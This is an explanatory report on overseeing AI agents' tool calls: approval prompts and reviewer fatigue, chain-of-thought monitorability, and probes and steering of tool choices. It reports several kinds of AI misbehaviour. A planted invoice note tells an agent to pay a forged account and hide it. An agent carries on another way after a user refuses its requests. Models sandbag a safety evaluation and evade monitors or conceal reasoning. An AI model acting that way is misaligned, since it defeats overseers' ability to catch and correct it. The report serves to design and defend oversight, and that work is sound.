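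Developers' own accounts also suggest that many requests get little attention. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), so warning people about the risks may not be enough.

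*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 people interviewed complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, so they don't show how many dangerous calls get through.

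Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

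### Approving each call or reviewing the result

The best argument for having a person approve each call is that someone has to be accountable for it. If the company sends €1,840 to a stranger, it can hold an employee responsible but not a classifier. The person may also know something that isn't in any record. An employee who knows that the March delivery never arrived would refuse the payment even if the account, the amount and the invoice all matched. The tester study can't measure this advantage, because anyone could see that the planted commands were dangerous. Reviewing a call afterwards is also too late if nobody can undo it.

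Reviewing results instead of approving each request saves a lot of time. The best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per request, and at that rate 100 approvals would take 55 minutes. Finished work is also easier to compare with what the user wanted than a series of separate commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic says engineers at Adobe and Nuro let agents run in this mode, then review the finished code changes.

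But people get tired of reviewing results too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some actions also leave no trace in the result. An agent can read a password file and send its contents elsewhere without changing a line of code. Only 20% of the developers surveyed log or audit their agents' actions. Reviewing results works best for changes that people can see and undo, such as edits to a document with a saved history, and reviewers need a log of everything else the agent did.

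### Which calls to send to a person

A person's time is best spent reviewing calls where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, and where the person may know something the harness can't look up. The harness should block calls that are never acceptable, such as sending passwords to an outside address. It can run and log calls that are easy to reverse.

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

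A person can also help when an automatic check lacks enough evidence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files and data went into an outgoing file, and it returns "unknown" if part of the history is missing. When they removed some of the records and had the monitor block every unknown case, agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. They suggest passing these cases to a person, with a note on which evidence is missing.

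The office assistant could search and read without approval, and could also make payments below a fixed limit to the account in the supplier record. Someone in the accounts department would always have to approve a payment to any other account. The assistant could then pay account 4471 without asking anyone, and the request to pay 9026 would stand out because such requests are rare.

No study has established how many prompts per session are safe. The testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so limiting prompts isn't enough by itself. But their detection rate after 50 prompts was so low that a design with dozens of prompts per session is hard to defend. A team could start with a limit of about five, which leaves time to read each one, and adjust it after testing its own reviewers.

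If one kind of request keeps using up the limit, the team should consider a fixed rule for it. But the harness shouldn't create that rule from past clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a wish to have the same thing approved automatically.

### What the screen should show

Approvers often see a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but allows whatever code is in that file to run. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original instruction word for word, the exact action, its consequence in one sentence, and links to the evidence. Salerno and colleagues add that the prompt should make clear whether the action can be undone. For the forged invoice, the screen could look like this:

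```
You asked:      "Pay the March invoice from Alder Paper
                and email them a confirmation."
This will:      send €1,840.00 to account ...9026
On file:        Alder Paper's account is ...4471
Source:         ...9026 comes from alder-march.pdf  [open]
Can be undone:  no

[Pay]   [Don't make this payment]   [Stop the whole task]
```

As with the record of a pending call, the harness has to fill in these lines, not the agent.

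Two ways to refuse are useful because agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had turned down several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. If the employee chooses "Don't make this payment", the assistant could still ask the supplier to confirm its bank details. "Stop the whole task" would prevent both the payment and the request.

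A clear summary can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed 13 of 120 violations, and an approver who trusts its summary may not look further. Their screen also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the summary and the same number with the plain log. For these cases, Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain step by step.

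For the most serious calls, the screen could require more than a click. *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, an article on the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, describes a proposal by the AI researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that people should state their reasons before approving something. This would be too slow for minor requests. For a payment to a new account, the screen could require the employee to enter the name of the person at Alder Paper who confirmed the change, which she can't do honestly without contacting the company.

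### Who may approve

The approver should be someone who can check whether the request is correct. For the payment, that could be someone in the accounts department who can call the supplier on a number the company already had, since the number on the invoice could also be false. A more senior manager without access to the supplier record can do little more than rely on what the approval screen shows.

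Approvers also need to be free to refuse. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let them stop it without penalty. If an employee gets into trouble whenever a refusal delays a genuine payment, she will learn to approve everything.

The harness also has to confirm that a person gave the answer. If an agent can operate the screen, it may be able to click its own approval button. In Biometric Update, Vuppala accepts an ordinary login for routine requests but recommends that risky ones require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check that a live person is present.

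### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A company can test its own approvers much as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally showing them a bad request. The harness has to keep these requests separate from real calls, so that nothing happens if someone approves one. The requests should resemble the mistakes the company fears, such as a payment with a changed account number or an email with an extra recipient, because an approver who would spot a command to delete every file may still miss these subtler errors.

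The test also needs unusual but legitimate requests, so that it measures false alarms as well as misses. *Permission Fatigue*, an article on the German site Dr. Web, describes a good example, the browser game "Continue? Y/N", which mixes destructive commands with routine ones and warns players who block too much.

Some planted cases should come early in a session and others late, to show whether attention drops. A few cases give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If an approver catches 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so it makes more sense to pool results across approvers and use them to compare screens or prompt limits. Staff should know that tests happen and learn the right answer straight after each one. The tests also make bad requests more common, which may keep people more alert, so the measured rate may not hold if the tests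 stop.

If approvers catch only about one in seven planted payments, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the company shouldn't rely on them to stop a forged invoice. It would be safer for the harness to block any payment to an account that isn't on file until someone has confirmed the new details with the supplier.

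## Whether the written reasoning explains the call

A request for approval often includes the agent's reasoning. For the Alder Paper payment, the model might have written, "The invoice lists the account ending 9026, so I'll pay that one." The model may have chosen the call before it wrote anything, so this sentence may not be the cause of the call, though a reviewer is inclined to read it that way.

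Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what the agent is doing, such as following an instruction hidden in a PDF. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work that found a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because its text leaves out an important factor. The invoice does list account 9026, but the sentence about that account has this fault because it doesn't mention the grey note.

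### Reading the decision before the text

To find out whether a decision comes before the reasoning, researchers look for it in the model's hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state *x* by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Researchers fit the weights *w* on runs whose outcome they know, then test the probe on other runs.

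The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random run that ended in a tool call than to a random run that didn't. Suppose three runs ended in a call and the probe gave them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two runs without a call got 0.6 and 0.3. The run with the call has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that always predicts the more common outcome also gets 0.5, even if its accuracy seems good.

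*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It used two benchmarks that mix requests needing a tool with requests that don't. When2Call includes requests that lack necessary information and requests that the available tools can't handle. The set drawn from BFCL combines simple tool tasks with requests that none of the tools fit.

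The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning and trained a probe to predict whether the run would end in a tool call. AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The predictions got worse soon after the reasoning began, then became almost perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

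### Pushing the decision the other way

A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. Steering tests for this by changing the hidden state and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the hidden states of runs with a call, subtracted the average for runs without one, and added a multiple of the difference while the model worked:

$$v = \mu_{\text{call}} - \mu_{\text{no call}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

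A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away. At full strength α was 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the hidden states are much larger. The researchers tried each direction on 100 requests per model and benchmark, with these results when the model wrote out its reasoning:

| Model and benchmark | Calls that steering removed | Calls that steering added |
|---|---|---|
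| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decision changed.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, the model wrote that the tool can't play music and made no call. Under steering, it again wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100 and made that call. A reviewer would have found an argument for the call in the text, but no sign of the steering vector that changed the outcome.

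Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered texts with the originals. They agreed on the category for 161 of the 215 calls that steering added. In 108 of these, the text contained an invented fact, value or user wish. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering removed a call, the text more often showed hesitation. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally ran the search straight away. With steering, its text treated the missing state as a problem and ended by asking the user for more details.

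Steering did not change every decision. When Qwen was steered away from a weather lookup for the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, it wrote more than three times as much, much of it doubt about whether the tool accepts states, and then made the same call as before.

### Why early prediction proves less than it seems

The request alone may determine whether the model needs a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues switched a model from calling a tool to answering in text by changing one verb in coding requests, for instance from "write" to "discuss". If the wording determines the outcome, any good summary of the request, such as a hidden state, will predict it.

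A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the decision. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool, not whether it would call one. Before the model wrote anything, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The models still called tools on many tasks they could have solved alone. So a hidden state can show that a tool is needed whether or not the model has decided to use it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could also decode the action itself and that steering could reverse it.

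A probe placed before the first word of reasoning reads a hidden state that depends only on the prompt. That state is the same every time the same request is run, so the probe cannot tell which runs will end in a call. If twelve of twenty runs end in a call and eight don't, the difference must arise later, in the reasoning or in the random choice of words. Running each request repeatedly would show how many decisions are still open when the reasoning starts. A probe that does well only on requests where all twenty runs agree gives little information about the others.

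A simpler control predicts the decision from the text of the request, without any hidden states. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) does, and its results suggest the opposite conclusion. It studies an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model was Qwen3-8B, from the same family as one of the two above. Before the reasoning, the hidden states showed little sign of the decision. A probe on them reached an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a predictor that used only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, though Mendi and Bent point out that some of that rise may come from the probe picking up a conclusion the model had just written down.

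They also trained a version of the model to give its decision directly. Its decision was readable at 0.997 before it produced any output, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. It also made better decisions about when to speak, so a team that requires written reasoning may lose accuracy.

Task difficulty seems to explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict five small models' answers to yes-or-no questions before the models reasoned, with AUROC ranging from 0.69 to 1.00. AUROC was lowest on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. On spotting anachronisms, reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma's accuracy, and the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly.

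The same pattern appears in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly require recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before another model could infer it from the reasoning text. On graduate-level science questions, R1's probe and the text-reading model improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap was smaller on the science questions than on the recall questions but didn't disappear.

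### What steering leaves open

A vector with α = 12 is twelve times the average difference between the two kinds of run, and it may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. At high strengths, the models tested by Cox and colleagues increasingly failed to give a readable answer, and pushes in irrelevant directions also changed up to about half of the answers. The unrelated vector in the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues changed nothing, so general damage is unlikely to explain the flipped decisions there. Still, at α = 4, the weakest setting, Qwen changed only 6% to 16% of its decisions.

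Gong and colleagues provide better evidence that the direction matters at ordinary strength. They added or subtracted the plain average difference once, just before the model's first word. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it removed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. With random vectors of the same size, these figures were 1.5% and 0.0%. The model ran without written reasoning, so the result shows that an internal state controls the decision, but it doesn't show what reasoning text would have added.

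Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so the vector could have changed the text, and the changed text could have produced the call. Their figures are compatible with this. At full strength, steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen's decisions with reasoning and 18% to 29% without it. This suggests that the reasoning affects the decision, though a longer output also gives the vector more tokens to act on. The judges' categories don't show whether the reasoning caused the call either. When no tool fits the request, any text that ends in a call has to contain a mistake, whether the mistake caused the call or was invented to defend it.

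Swapping the texts would separate these possibilities. Researchers could give the steered reasoning about "Baby Shark" to the unsteered model. If that model then called `set_volume`, the text would be enough to cause the call. They could also give the original reasoning to the steered model. If it still made the call, the vector would be causing it without changing the written reasoning.

Cox and colleagues ran a related test without steering. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 model-task combinations. When they replaced it with a wrong argument, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, even though a probe could read those answers almost perfectly beforehand. The written reasoning can therefore change a model's answer even when the model already has one.

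Tests that alter the written reasoning need a control for the disruption to the format. In Mendi and Bent's study, cutting off the reasoning changed many of the decisions, but replacing it with meaningless text of the same length changed even more of them, so much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, which is evidence that the content also had a modest influence.

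For the errand, the most useful experiment would test a choice between two arguments to `pay`. The employee's request makes a call to `pay` almost certain, so an early signal for that call would be unsurprising. The risk is in the choice between 4471 and 9026, which the agent can't make until it has read the PDF. None of these studies tested that kind of choice.

### What the text can reveal

Written reasoning can help a reviewer even if it doesn't fully explain what caused the call. Suppose the office assistant writes, "The note says not to mention the new account in the confirmation, so I'll leave it out." The pending `pay` call contains nothing about concealment, and the confirmation email doesn't exist yet, but that sentence would give the reviewer a reason to stop the payment and open the PDF.

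Some misconduct barely shows in a model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does poorly on a safety evaluation. A monitor that sees only the actions can't easily tell this from a lack of ability, but the model's reasoning may show the intention.

Long tasks may also force a model to write out its reasoning. A model can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so if a task takes many steps that build on each other, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. OpenAI's tests fit this so far, since Astra didn't seem able to hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. But this applies only to tasks that are too hard to do without writing, which excludes simple ones like copying an account number from a PDF.

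### How monitorable current models are

A common test of faithfulness puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An agent's reasoning might similarly leave out a note in an invoice that influenced its tool call.

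Other measurements are more favourable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person needs to reach the same output). Several leading models scored well on these measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. The method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues want developers to test separately against models that try to evade monitoring. A fluent defence of a decision already made could score well on both measures.

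OpenAI's tests ask instead whether a second model can answer a specific question about a run, such as whether a hint changed the answer. The score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of true cases that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

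OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. It could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

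The system card also reports a decline when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of it to shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty. The gap between Astra and Sol mostly disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in a few tests. In one of them, a change in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument from long tasks.

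Whether this trend continues depends partly on how companies build and train their models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that models which reason in internal numbers instead of words would be harder to inspect. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about the legibility of Astra's own reasoning than about other companies, which might take the technique further until the reasoning steps became opaque. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture didn't cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. In tests of two much smaller looped models, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that could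 read the reasoning. More loops made the reasoning less informative on some tasks when the models were told to conceal something, but made little difference on most tasks.

### Using the reasoning at the gate

Suspicious reasoning should count for more than clean reasoning. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor finds something suspicious in the reasoning behind 60% of bad payments and 2% of good ones. A warning raises the chance that a payment is bad from 0.1% to about 2.9%, which is ample reason to hold it. Clean reasoning lowers the chance to about 0.04%, which is some help, but a payment to an unknown account would still need a check. Clean reasoning is also weaker evidence when the model writes less.

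A harness can build this difference into the gate by letting a monitor that reads the reasoning hold a call but never approve one, so that persuasive reasoning can't get a payment approved. The monitor should also see the actions. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, but in its sabotage tests, monitors that could see actions did better than those that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI uses both to monitor Astra. The model or rule that grants approval can work without the reasoning, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does.

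Factual claims in the reasoning need a source. If the agent writes that Alder Paper confirmed its new bank details, the harness can look for the confirmation in the mailbox or ask whoever took the phone call. If it finds none, the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported, however plausible it sounds. The approval screen should show the reasoning below the amount, the recipient and the bank account on file, and label it as the agent's own explanation.

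The gate should then base its decision on what the call will do and who authorized it. It should hold a payment to 9026 no matter how careful the reasoning is, and it can allow an authorized payment to 4471 even if the agent wrote no reasoning.

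## Reading a pending tool choice from the model's internal state

An agent's reasoning and tool calls both come from the model's hidden states, which anyone running the model can read. A monitor reading these states could warn the harness before the model writes a call. In 2026, several research groups tested how well these states predict whether a request needs a tool, which tool the model will choose, and whether the call will be wrong.

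### A vector for each tool

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method. The researchers give the model a list of tools, a request and the opening of a tool call, so that the next thing it writes should be a tool's name. They record the hidden state at that point for two or three sample requests per tool, then average each tool's states to get its vector.

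To predict the tool for a new request, they compare its hidden state *h* with each tool vector *v* by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The predicted tool is the one with the highest similarity.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose "Pay the rent" gives (5, 1, 0) and "Transfer €200 to the cleaners" gives (3, 3, 0). Their average, (4, 2, 0), is the vector for `pay`. Sample requests for the other tools give (1, 4, 0) for `send_mail` and (0, 1, 3) for `search_mail`. Two new requests then compare as follows:

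| Request | Hidden state | `pay` | `send_mail` | `search_mail` | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay Alder Paper's March invoice" | (4, 2, 1) | 0.976 | 0.635 | 0.345 | 0.341 |
| "Sort out the March invoice with Alder Paper" | (3, 4, 1) | 0.877 | 0.904 | 0.434 | 0.027 |

The first request clearly matches `pay`. The second is slightly closer to `send_mail` than to `pay`, but the employee could have meant either. Wu and colleagues treat a small gap like this as a warning that the model may choose the wrong tool.

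The same vectors can also change the choice. To steer from tool *a* to tool *b*, the researchers add part of the difference between the two vectors:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_b - v_a)$$

With α = 0.7, steering the first request from `pay` to `send_mail` changes its state from (4, 2, 1) to (1.9, 3.4, 1). Its similarity to `pay` falls to 0.801, and its similarity to `send_mail` rises to 0.935.

### How often steering changed the tool

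Wu and colleagues tested steering on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They used a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Depending on the model, steering switched the call to the target in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs.

Many of the failures occurred because the researchers changed the hidden state only once, just before the model's first token. At the last layer, this change can directly affect only that token. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get", so changing the first token couldn't switch a request from `get_weather` to `get_news`. This limits success to 165 of the 210 pairs, and the three best models reached 161 to 163.

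Steering worked less well on real tools. One test used 15 programming interfaces from ToolBench, three in each of five subject areas, with names that began with the subject. Steering moved the call to the right subject in 87% to 100% of pairs, but to the right interface in only 23% to 37%. It never worked in the pairs sampled from within one subject. It also never switched the call between `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors are nearly parallel. An office assistant may also have similar tools, such as one that pays immediately and one that schedules a payment, and the difference could matter a great deal.

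Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering vector that directly raises the scores of tool names. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched, so steering there seems to work only by making the target's name more likely as the next word. But in the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage over simply raising the name's score, 92% to 100% of the switches remained. In the three models they examined most closely, part of the choice therefore forms before the model prepares the name.

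### Reading the choice or just the request

Tool vectors raise the same doubt as early predictions of a tool call, since they may reflect only the request and not the model's choice. Wu and colleagues checked this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that several of these studies use. The table shows how often each method found the correct tool:

| Method | Correct tool |
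|---|---|
| Tool vectors, three instruction-tuned models | 53–74% |
| Sentence encoder that receives only the request | 81% |
| The same three models, writing the call themselves | 90–95% |

A sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, did better than the tool vectors without access to the agent's hidden states. In four base models, which hadn't yet gone through instruction training, the hidden states pointed to the right tool in 61% to 82% of cases, but the models wrote the right call in only 2% to 10%. Being able to read a tool's label from the hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model is about to call that tool.

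Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a larger advantage for hidden states. They trained probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change, such as a booking, or only for information. The probes got all three right for 93% to 95% of 920 test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for methods that used only the text.

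The difference grew when the wording was misleading. One request mentions 44 USB-C cables in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for the number of cables in that report. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the request already includes the answer. On 220 requests like this, the probes got all three answers right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text methods.

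The two studies asked different questions and used the hidden states differently. Wu and colleagues averaged last-layer hidden states over a few requests per tool, while Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests and chose the best layer for each question. Trained probes may pick up information that a simple average misses. Wu and colleagues did try a trained classifier on BFCL, but it had few examples and beat the averages on only one of five models. A monitor built on hidden states is worth testing against a text-only method such as a sentence encoder, including on misleading requests, because the encoder needs no access to the agent's model.

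Knowing that a request calls for a change is also less useful once a call is pending, because the harness can then look up whether the tool changes anything, provided the tool's author has declared this correctly. The probe would help more at the start of a task. If it indicates that the employee only wants information, the harness could leave `pay` off the list of tools for that task.

### Whether the model needs a tool

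Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool for a task, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. They labeled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, so the same task can have different labels for different models. Some tasks were easy, such as finding the capital of France, while others were almost impossible without a tool, such as questions about invented people and events.

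Within each of the three difficulty levels, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.96, which suggests the probes weren't just detecting which tasks look hard. On tasks that required three steps in a row, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. Probes trained on three of the five kinds of task in a category worked about as well in practice as probes trained on all five.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to influence the model. If the probe predicted that no tool was necessary, they started the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, they started it with a statement that it needed one. Averaged over six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The results varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow the opening sentence, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 83.1% to 88.3%.

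These models often call tools they don't need. Given 750 easy tasks and no special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls. Gong and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They removed parts of Qwen3-8B's prompt and found that the template showing how to write a tool call creates a strong tendency to make one. With the template but no tool descriptions or role instructions, the model almost always started a call, even when the user asked it only to discuss code. In the full prompt, words such as "discuss" suppress this tendency.

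Their steering vector changed the model's first token in all 200 held-out pairs of coding requests. It also worked on every test request for web searches, database queries and emails, after they adjusted its length for each kind. But they had selected coding pairs in which changing a single verb changed the model's decision. In the long customer-service conversations described earlier, which they hadn't selected this way, the vector removed only 36.7% of calls. A near-perfect result on matched prompts is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the same vector would control an agent at work.

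### Sparse features before each action

A probe's score comes without an explanation, so Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to make it easier to audit with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as passwords or dates. They tested this on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded multi-step tasks. Before each step, one probe used the features to predict whether that step should be a tool call, and another predicted how risky the tool would be.

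The first probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that read the ordinary hidden states were right on 81.8% and 81.0%, so using the features lowered accuracy somewhat. Sun and colleagues' probes were right on 85% to 89% of their tasks, but these figures aren't directly comparable because Tatsat and Shater used longer conversations, took the correct answer from the recorded next step, and didn't test whether the model could have managed without a tool.

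The risk probe was 90.3% accurate for GPT-OSS, but about 89% of the calls in that test were low-risk, so a probe that always predicted "low" would have done nearly as well. It identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls. On BFCL, which it wasn't trained on, its predictions matched the expected risk level only 46.6% of the time. In one stock-trading example, it classified all five steps as high-risk, including two that only looked up information.

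The features also give an auditor only a limited explanation of the probes' predictions. For GPT-OSS, the top five for predicting a tool call include several about numbers and one that a language model labelled "legal and formal language". Some features for predicting risk make more sense, such as Gemma's features for passwords and logins. Setting the ten most important features to zero changed 4 of 10 predictions from the GPT-OSS probe. This shows which features the probe relies on, but the researchers didn't test whether the model itself uses them to choose an action.

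The method may be most useful for finding missing calls. In one test, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these cases. When the model did make a call, it named the right tool 90.8% of the time. With results from Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, this suggests that these models are better at choosing between tools than at deciding whether to use one, so a probe is more useful for the latter decision. A gate that only holds pending calls would not catch a missing call, such as a supplier record lookup that the assistant never makes, unless a rule requires that step.

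### Detecting a wrong call

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two closest tools could warn of a wrong choice, using four models and about 500 BFCL requests for each. The gap distinguished wrong choices from right ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. The difference in probability between the first tokens of the two most likely tool names, a simpler signal, scored 0.56 to 0.61. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well as the gap but took much longer.

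These results are based on few mistakes. Gemma 3 12B chose the wrong tool only 13 times, so the AUROC of 0.78 for that model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.90. Wu and colleagues therefore don't recommend a threshold for the alarm.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct tool calls from incorrect ones, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the finished call. They ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL requests each, and left the weakest out of the probe analysis. Most models' probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, and their average AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

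The higher scores that Yeats and colleagues report don show that their method would outperform the gap at the same task. They trained their probes on labelled mistakes and gave them the complete call, including its arguments. The probes also had to detect more kinds of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues counted 16 wrong tool names in 469 calls, while Yeats and colleagues counted 47% of answers as wrong, mostly because an argument had the wrong data type, such as text where the tool expected a number. Schema validation would catch that kind of mistake without a probe.

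A probe would be more useful for arguments with the right type but the wrong value. Such errors occurred in 3% to 9% of all answers from the models Yeats and colleagues kept. Probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax also detected errors they had not been trained on, namely unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. The probes may therefore detect something general about incorrect calls, at least within this benchmark.

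Fine-tuning may affect how well a probe works. Yeats and colleagues compared two models built from the same base. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 0.72 to 0.83 on Hermes 3, which has extra training in tool use. The two models made different mistakes, which may explain part of the difference. A team that replaces or retrains its model would still need to retest its probe.

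### What an AUROC of 0.7 means for rare errors

A team can't use an AUROC of 0.7 alone to predict how many alarms it will get, because the number of alarms also depends on the threshold and on how rare errors are.

A rough estimate is possible if the scores of correct and wrong calls both follow bell curves of the same width. To catch a share TPR of the wrong calls, the alarm then also flags this share of the correct ones:

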